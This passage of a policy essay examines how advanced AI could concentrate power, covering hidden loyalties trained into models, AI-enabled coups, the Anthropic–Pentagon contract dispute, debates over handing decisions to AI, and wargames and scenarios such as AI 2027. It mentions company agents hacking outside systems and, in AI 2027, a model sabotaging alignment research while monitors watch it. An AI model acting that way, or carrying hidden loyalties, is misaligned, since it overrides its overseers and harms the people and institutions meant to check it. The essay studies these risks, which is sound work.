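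Soldiers will probably be harder to replace than engineers, since robotics has advanced more slowly than other AI. AI companies are already replacing much of their engineers' work with AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September. Staff still supervise this work, and employees have been a useful check on AI companies. For example, employees warned OpenAI's executives before the company's agents began hacking outside systems. But as AI does more of the work, someone who wants to train a hidden loyalty into a model needs to involve fewer colleagues.

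### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to forbid their models from helping anyone take power illegitimately, to check the models for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

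Anthropic already has a rule of the first kind. It trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, under which the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this rule with some admiration but doubts that "corporate ethics survive contact with quarterly earnings reports". Hall (2026) objects in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that the document is not really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can change it at will.

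Such a rule is therefore more useful against customers and junior employees than against the people who run the company, who could order a version of the model without it. It would still help a little against them, because they would need staff willing to retrain the model and keep quiet.

Hidden loyalties are hard to find because a model might show one only in rare circumstances, such as when a particular person gives an order during a crisis. Auditors are much more likely to find one if they can inspect the training data and the records of who changed it than if they can only question the finished model. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in late 2026 could do some of this work if they can see those records.

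Sharing the strongest systems more widely to avoid concentrating power makes it harder to keep them from attackers. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview kept the model from attackers, but it left more power with the company and its partners. A reasonable compromise would be to also give early access to congressional committees, courts and independent watchdogs, which could use the model to examine what the executive and the companies were doing. The public would still have to wait for access.

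Using several suppliers would limit the damage any one of them could do. If three companies each provided a third of an army's AI and one company's model had a hidden loyalty, the other two-thirds of the systems could still resist. But generals might prefer a single system because it is easier to coordinate, and a government in a hurry to beat China would have a reason to agree.

### Whether a constitution can bind the holder of superintelligence

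Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Power ~ ∞* (2024) asks whether constitutional government could survive superintelligence. Republics have long limited rulers by dividing power so that no person or institution can overrule all the others. Superintelligence might concentrate so much power that no such limit would be credible.

Suppose Congress orders a defence agency to hand over its superintelligence, and the agency's head refuses. A court can rule against him and the president can send troops to his data centre. But if the system can defeat a foreign army, it could probably defeat those troops too, leaving Congress with no way to enforce its order.

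Whoever controls the leading AI would not need a decisive strategic advantage over foreign countries to seize power at home. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect China from a country with much better AI, but judges, legislators and voters have no such deterrent. AI that gives a country only a moderate lead could therefore be too weak to conquer a rival but strong enough to overthrow that country's own government.

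Constitutional checks may also be less independent of one another than they look. Legislators, judges and journalists have to understand what a government is doing before they can object to it. If none of them can follow how its AI works, these checks could all fail at once.

The argument that a lead would concentrate power is strongest if one group suddenly gets a system far beyond everyone else's. If AI improves gradually and each branch of government has access to similar systems, the branches could keep checking one another much as they do now. A country would have to arrange this access early, because a branch that had pulled far ahead could refuse to share.

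One alternative is to build the limits into the AI, so that it refuses unlawful orders as a soldier should. But laws are often unclear, and somebody has to decide whether an order is lawful. If the AI decides, it takes over part of a court's job, and if its developer decides, the developer has a veto over the government. American officials objected to that kind of veto in 2026.

### Amodei's limit on democratic governments

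In The Adolescence of Technology, Amodei ranks democracies with competitive AI second among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which is needed to fight disease but can attack the body. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own citizens, but AI needs so few operators that a government could get around those safeguards. He thinks some of them are already eroding in some democracies.

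His answer is that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies this to four uses:

| Use of AI | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of a country's own people | Never legitimate |
| Mass propaganda aimed at them | Never legitimate |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Sometimes needed for defence, with great caution and safeguards |
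| Advice on strategy | Useful for defence, with scrutiny and safeguards |

His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without persuading anyone else to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists this danger first. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons directly.

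Amodei does not think existing law is enough. He suspects that the US Constitution would allow the government to record every conversation in public. Until now the recordings would have been of little use because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and identify disloyal citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, and eventually an international taboo that treats some uses of AI as crimes against humanity.

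These proposals would mostly rely on the government to restrain itself. Congress would have to pass the laws, and the executive would have to obey them, often in programmes that few outsiders can see. An adversary's conduct could also loosen the limit. In February 2026 Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. That may be true, but it would give an official who wanted more power a motive to exaggerate what the adversary was doing.

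### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce part of this limit by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains.

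Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude on defence contracts. Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran at the time, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune.

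The government argued that elected leaders should control the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the president and his department, "not a tech company", the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for disagreeing. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

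The courts reached different conclusions. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. In August a federal judge in California, ruling on a parallel designation, found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company and were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

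On 25 September the Washington court upheld the supply chain risk label under a different law, by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

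Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared something that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Anthropic feared that AI would let the government watch and coerce people without needing many others to cooperate. The Pentagon feared that a supplier would secretly build its own priorities into a system the military relied on. Training a model to refuse illegitimate orders, which Anthropic sees as a safeguard, therefore looks like a risk to the Pentagon. Publishing the model's rules and letting independent auditors check them would help, because the Pentagon would at least know in advance what the model would refuse to do.

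Blanche had a good point about who should make the rules. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can forbid mass surveillance could also forbid something voters want. But his argument is weaker if the law has the gaps Amodei describes, because "all lawful purposes" would then include some kinds of surveillance Congress has never considered. Goldman saw the conflict as a sign that a few executives and officials hold too much power over AI. The deadline supports her reading, since one cabinet secretary and one chief executive had three days to settle a question about surveillance of a whole country.

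The contract failed to enforce Amodei's limit. The Pentagon can turn to other AI companies, and those companies have seen what can happen to one that refuses. The courts were independent enough for one to rule against the government, which a Chinese company in Anthropic's position could hardly expect. But the first such ruling on the merits came six months after the dispute began, and if AI were improving quickly, a government could gain a great deal of power in that time. Neither the California ruling nor the September one settled whether the Pentagon may use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic had prohibited.

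### The argument over handing decisions to AI

A democracy might also lose power to AI without a coup, by choosing to hand over its decisions. The heads of the leading AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think people will, and often should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases. They compare this to letting cars drive themselves once the cars are safer than human drivers.

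Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In 2024, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think deserves reward, though perhaps based on human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

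Before Mills's report appeared, other AI leaders had publicly taken the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that many people in AI safety expect such a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

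Amodei answered on the day the report appeared. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that letting AI govern society was different from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since their companies were building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him. Axios stood by Mills's story, which it had published, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

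Amodei's distinction works well for cars and drugs but less well for government, because much of governing consists of tasks such as deciding who gets benefits, whom to inspect and which suspects to investigate. AI could take over each of these tasks for good reasons, until few officials were left who could refuse an improper order. A country could then lose the protection that comes from needing human cooperation, without anyone planning a coup. Whoever controlled the AI's instructions would have far more power than any previous president.

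The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Elections would continue, but voters could not judge what their government was doing. A race would make this more likely, because a country that leaves decisions to people may fear losing to one that lets AI make them faster. Amodei accepts some of this danger, saying that letting AI build new generations of models with too little supervision could make them advance too fast for people to control or adapt to.

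### People outside the leading countries

Even if American democracy survived, most of the world would have no vote in it, since Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. A coalition of democracies would include more people but would still leave out most of those a catastrophe could harm.

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, makes this objection to an essay on AI policy that Amodei published in June 2026. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for independent testing of frontier models and for governments to have the power to block dangerous ones. But Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their rules and share chips among themselves, and leaves universal participation for later. Ryan argues as follows:

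1. An engineered disease or an AI that escapes control would harm people in every country, whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.
2. Inspectors therefore have to see what is happening wherever the risks are, including in countries that the coalition does not trust.
3. Governments are more likely to obey rules that they helped to write.
4. A closed coalition cannot easily provide either inspection or consent, so the institutions have to be global.

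He adds that Amodei's plan mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. A coalition that claims authority because it is democratic weakens that claim when it excludes the people its rules affect. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next major advance in AI, and he wants the most exposed countries to have a central role in setting standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

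Ryan's argument about inspection is convincing, because rules that apply only to democracies leave Chinese labs unchecked. His use of nuclear history is more doubtful. He praises the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA for including rivals, but the treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. Nearly every country has joined, yet the strongest states kept their advantage. A global AI body could also preserve the strongest states' advantage. Many governments at the United Nations do not answer to their own voters, so even if every state had a vote, many people would still be unrepresented.

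He accepts that verification is hard, noting that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and concludes that the work should start early. Supporters of a coalition could agree and still want democracies to write the first rules while the global talks continued. The two plans conflict mainly over chips, because the coalition would be withholding them from China while asking China to admit inspectors.

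Supporters of a coalition also argue that several democracies can check one another, as they already do in trade and defence. An American president who abused AI, for example, would need chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands to stay ahead. Supporters add that if democracies gave up their lead, the next leader might be the Chinese Communist Party, which neither foreigners nor Chinese citizens can vote out.

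The argument that democracies would check one another is weaker than it sounds. Most advanced AI computing clusters are in the United States. Allies could cut off the supply of new chips, but the clusters would keep the ones they already have. Such a boycott would take effect over months or years, perhaps too slowly to stop a coup. Allies have also had little influence on American AI policy recently, and the Trump administration lobbied against the European Union's AI law.

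The comparison with the Communist Party is much stronger. American voters, courts and journalists can still restrain their government, and a person in Kenya or Brazil could reasonably prefer a leading country with some restraints to one with almost none. But this comparison justifies only as much of a lead as is needed to prevent Chinese domination. If the lead grew so large that nobody could restrain the United States, the country could also stop being a democracy, and its lead over the Party would then no longer protect anyone from dictatorship.

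### One project, several companies or a coalition

How a country organises AI development affects who could misuse it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, borrow an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think freedom survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out of this corridor on either side, by helping the state control everyone or by making private organisations more powerful than the state.

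A single national project makes the first of these outcomes more likely because it would put the best AI, the people who understand it and much of the country's compute under one command. Someone would also need the final say over how the project's systems behave. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the most obvious arrangement, in which the project's governing board has ultimate authority, even over changes to the project's constitution. After a large intelligence explosion, that board could have a decisive advantage over the rest of the world unless others checked it quickly.

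Several competing companies can check one another, and the government can check all of them. But more companies also mean more groups that might try to seize power. Suppose the leaders of any one project have a 2 percent chance of trying. With five projects, the chance that at least one tries is almost 10 percent. Five projects are safer than one only if competition makes each attempt less than about a fifth as likely to succeed as it would be with a single project. That is plausible while the companies have similar capabilities, but not if one gets far ahead.

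Private companies also exercise power that nobody voted to give them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution*, argues that a few firms are writing the rules for how citizens read, deliberate and decide, and that the people subject to those rules have "no exit and no voice". Regulation would help, but how governments regulate also matters. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that advanced AI raises security problems but fears that secret controls could leave the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. He wants to divide the work among civilian and intelligence agencies, Congress and outside organisations.

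| Arrangement | Who could most easily seize power | Main check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The president or the project's leaders | Congress, the courts and the project's staff | Secrecy, or AI that replaces the staff |
| Several companies | The leaders of a company that pulls ahead, or a government that takes over its models | Competitors with similar AI, and regulators | One company gets far ahead, or the government excludes companies that refuse its demands |
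| A coalition | The member with most of the compute | Other members' votes and control of chip supplies | That member ignores the vote and keeps the computers |

A coalition could be the safest arrangement for preventing a concentration of power inside democracies, but only if its members shared control of its AI systems. It could spread its data centres among its members, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants, and require several members to approve the use of its strongest models. The United States would have to give up much of its advantage over its allies, which no American government has offered to do. A coalition that shared rules but left most of the compute in American hands would offer little more protection than the United States leading alone.

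Several companies under strict public oversight are a more realistic choice than a national project, and less likely to concentrate power. But their rivalry makes it harder for any of them to slow down. A government could ease that pressure by setting common limits on how fast they develop AI, without merging the companies or taking control of their models. It would also have to accept that some suppliers will refuse some of its requests, which the Pentagon was not willing to do in 2026.

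## Evidence from simulation games, scenarios and surveys

No government has yet had to decide whether to give up a lead in AI because its own systems seemed to be escaping control, but players in simulation games have faced versions of this choice many times. Some of these players were officials and AI experts, so the games give some idea of which arguments persuade such people in a crisis.

### Intelligence Rising

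Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games that took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each turn has three stages:

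1. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of. It also divides its research effort among technologies on a chart of which discoveries depend on which.
2. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen.
3. A facilitator works out the results of all the choices together, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

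In the games, a race usually developed between the companies. They emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work, according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the danger early, building trust over years, and eventually signing agreements that the parties can verify and enforce.

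This is evidence against relying on a lead alone. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's entente strategy, which also aims at an agreement, though the games suggest that the trust needed for one takes years to build. The companies' behaviour also fits the objection that a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another.

The game's designers built a race into it, so it is not evidence that countries or companies will race. They also wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The limit of two policy actions may exaggerate how much safety work interferes with other goals, since a team that uses one action on safety has only one left for everything else. The findings are the reflections of three senior facilitators, and several of the paper's authors helped to design the game. Players also had no shareholders or voters to answer to, and their gambles put no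 lives at risk.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players take the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders as players. Each run lasted two hours, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 people per run. RAND says it has now run hundreds of these simulations.

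*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the most relevant scenario. American intelligence agencies first tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has already built what it considers AGI and asks the government for support. The United States therefore seems to be ahead, but the players can't be sure that either claim is true.

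Players disagreed about what to do with this apparent lead. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Players more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an "entente" with China, meaning an understanding between the two countries rather than Amodei's coalition of democracies.

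Players also disagreed about how much building AGI first would matter. Those who thought it would bring a real advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. In a real crisis, the belief that a lead was decisive could therefore weaken checks on the government before anyone knew whether the belief was true.

Two Moonshots gives some support to critics who doubt that a leader will use its lead for safety. The same apparent lead made some players want to go faster and others to negotiate, depending on what they already believed about AI. Six runs are too few to estimate how a real administration would divide. Players are also told that China is racing to AGI, which Rendall and colleagues dispute, so the game can test how officials might respond to such a race but not whether one exists.

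In several other exercises, being ahead of China would have helped less. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players faced a cyberattack by rogue AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions held in 2026, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for cyberattacks. A government that caught up with its rivals by building a national champion could face the same problem.

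Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on a biological scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* to suggest monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, watching for disease outbreaks, and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. These measures do not depend on having a lead either, although counterintelligence would also help to protect one.

### AI 2027 and a lead of two months

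In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the United States decides whether to use its lead over China to improve safety. The leading American company is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, which shortens the American lead. By that autumn OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any person. Weaker models that monitor Agent-4 find signs that it is sabotaging research into its own alignment.

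The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor until it knows what is wrong. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. That lead is worth more than it sounds, because the scenario assumes that an AI researcher of this kind makes research about 25 times as fast. Two months would then be worth about four years of research at the ordinary human pace. The story has two endings, which depend on whether OpenBrain slows down:

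| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | A joint company and government committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model |
| Safety work | Quick fixes hide the warning signs | Outside researchers join, and new models reason in a form that people can monitor |
| American compute | OpenBrain continues at almost full speed | The government combines the leading American projects |
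| China | Offers major concessions for a pause, which the United States refuses | Builds a misaligned superintelligence, which makes a deal with the American one |
| Result | AI kills everyone with a biological weapon | A small committee controls superintelligence and mostly uses it well |

In the slowdown, OpenBrain leads by only two months, so it cannot pause for long. It stays ahead because the government gives it the compute of other American companies. Parrack similarly argues that the United States could slow down and rely on its larger supply of chips to recover. In the scenario, researchers can then catch misalignment as it appears because the new models' reasoning is readable, and they solve alignment before China's weaker AI can overtake theirs.

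For this to work, the monitors must notice that Agent-4 is misaligned, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that they would not. The committee must act on incomplete evidence, and alignment must be solvable in the time available. Even then, the United States avoids losing control of AI by giving a few executives and officials power over everyone else. A good outcome depends on these people using that power well, which is a weak safeguard against them seizing power permanently.

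In the race ending, DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and his experts have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the US president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue. China behaves much as Aschenbrenner expects a losing rival to, but the bargain fails because the United States, which is ahead, no longer wants one. In September 2026, President Trump gave a similar reason for not slowing down.

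That resemblance makes the story more plausible, but it cannot show how likely the events are. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the size of the lead, the theft, the warning signs and the vote, and changing any of these could change the ending. For example, switching two votes would have stopped the use of Agent-4. They say they were aiming for predictive accuracy and did not intend even the slowdown ending as a recommendation.

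### From spending a lead to making a deal

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since changed its forecast and published a plan of its own. *AI 2027* predicted superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, predicted that it would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive. One of the forecasters has also said that the race between AI companies was closer than the original scenario assumed, though one company might still lead by a couple of months within a few years.

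*AI 2040*, unlike the earlier story, recommends a course of action, which the group calls Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the essential part is a joint system of AI regulation with China. In the scenario, a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that events are getting out of control. Its analysts warn that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone, so the government seeks a joint agreement.

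Plan A depends on a deal because no realistic lead would be long enough for a ten-year delay. A seven-month lead would cover about 6 percent of it, and even the 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would cover only a fifth. The economy would still roughly double every year during the delay, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Governments might struggle to keep up even with this slower path.

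Two tabletop exercises suggest that a lead could still help secure a deal. In one, which resembled Plan A, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the human players won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won that game easily, which one player attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States.

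If that is right, it matters a great deal that the cautious country is in the lead. This is probably the best support the games give to the case for a democratic lead, but it is weak. Each version could have ended differently with other players, and the organisers decided in advance which government would be cautious. The cautious American government in the first game was also unlike the one the organisers expect in reality.

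### What the American public prefers

In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Yet nearly four in five thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

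These answers are consistent if people think the country can be careful and still stay ahead, as supporters of a democratic lead hope. But the question about rules did not mention China, and someone who accepts slower development in general might not accept it if it meant falling behind China. The phrase "data security" may also have raised support for the rules among people who worry more about their privacy than about losing control of AI.

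In an earlier poll, from mid-2024, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked American voters how the country should use its position in the AI race. Half wanted it to use its advantage to stop other countries from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage.

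Both answers presuppose a race, and the more popular one also presupposes that the United States is ahead and can make other countries obey its rules. A voter who preferred a joint slowdown with China could only choose between two kinds of American dominance or say "don't know". The poll is therefore weaker evidence that voters want a lead at all than that they would prefer one used for safety rather than speed.

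Public opinion has also had limited influence on policy. Two months after the Gallup survey, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan set out to remove regulation. Few people choose a president because of AI policy, so a government can ignore voters' views on it without losing many votes.

Chinese polling is harder to compare. In an Ipsos survey from 2024, 83 percent of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. That suggests more enthusiasm for AI in China, but someone who likes AI products could still want strict safety rules. Ipsos reached its Chinese respondents online, and they were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. They may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

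### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers are more divided than the American public about how fast AI should advance. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity's future, about 38 percent thought faster progress would be, and the rest preferred the current speed. Grace and colleagues asked about worldwide progress, without presupposing a race or asking who should be ahead. More than two-thirds of respondents, including some who wanted faster progress, also wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

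The median researcher put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure has much less reason to give up part of a lead to prevent loss of control, though other dangers might still justify giving it up.

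Respondents to both surveys answered before AI agents had attacked a real company or done a large share of AI research, and many may have changed their minds since. Machine learning experts also have no special knowledge of how the US or Chinese government would behave in a race, and superforecasters have built their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two.
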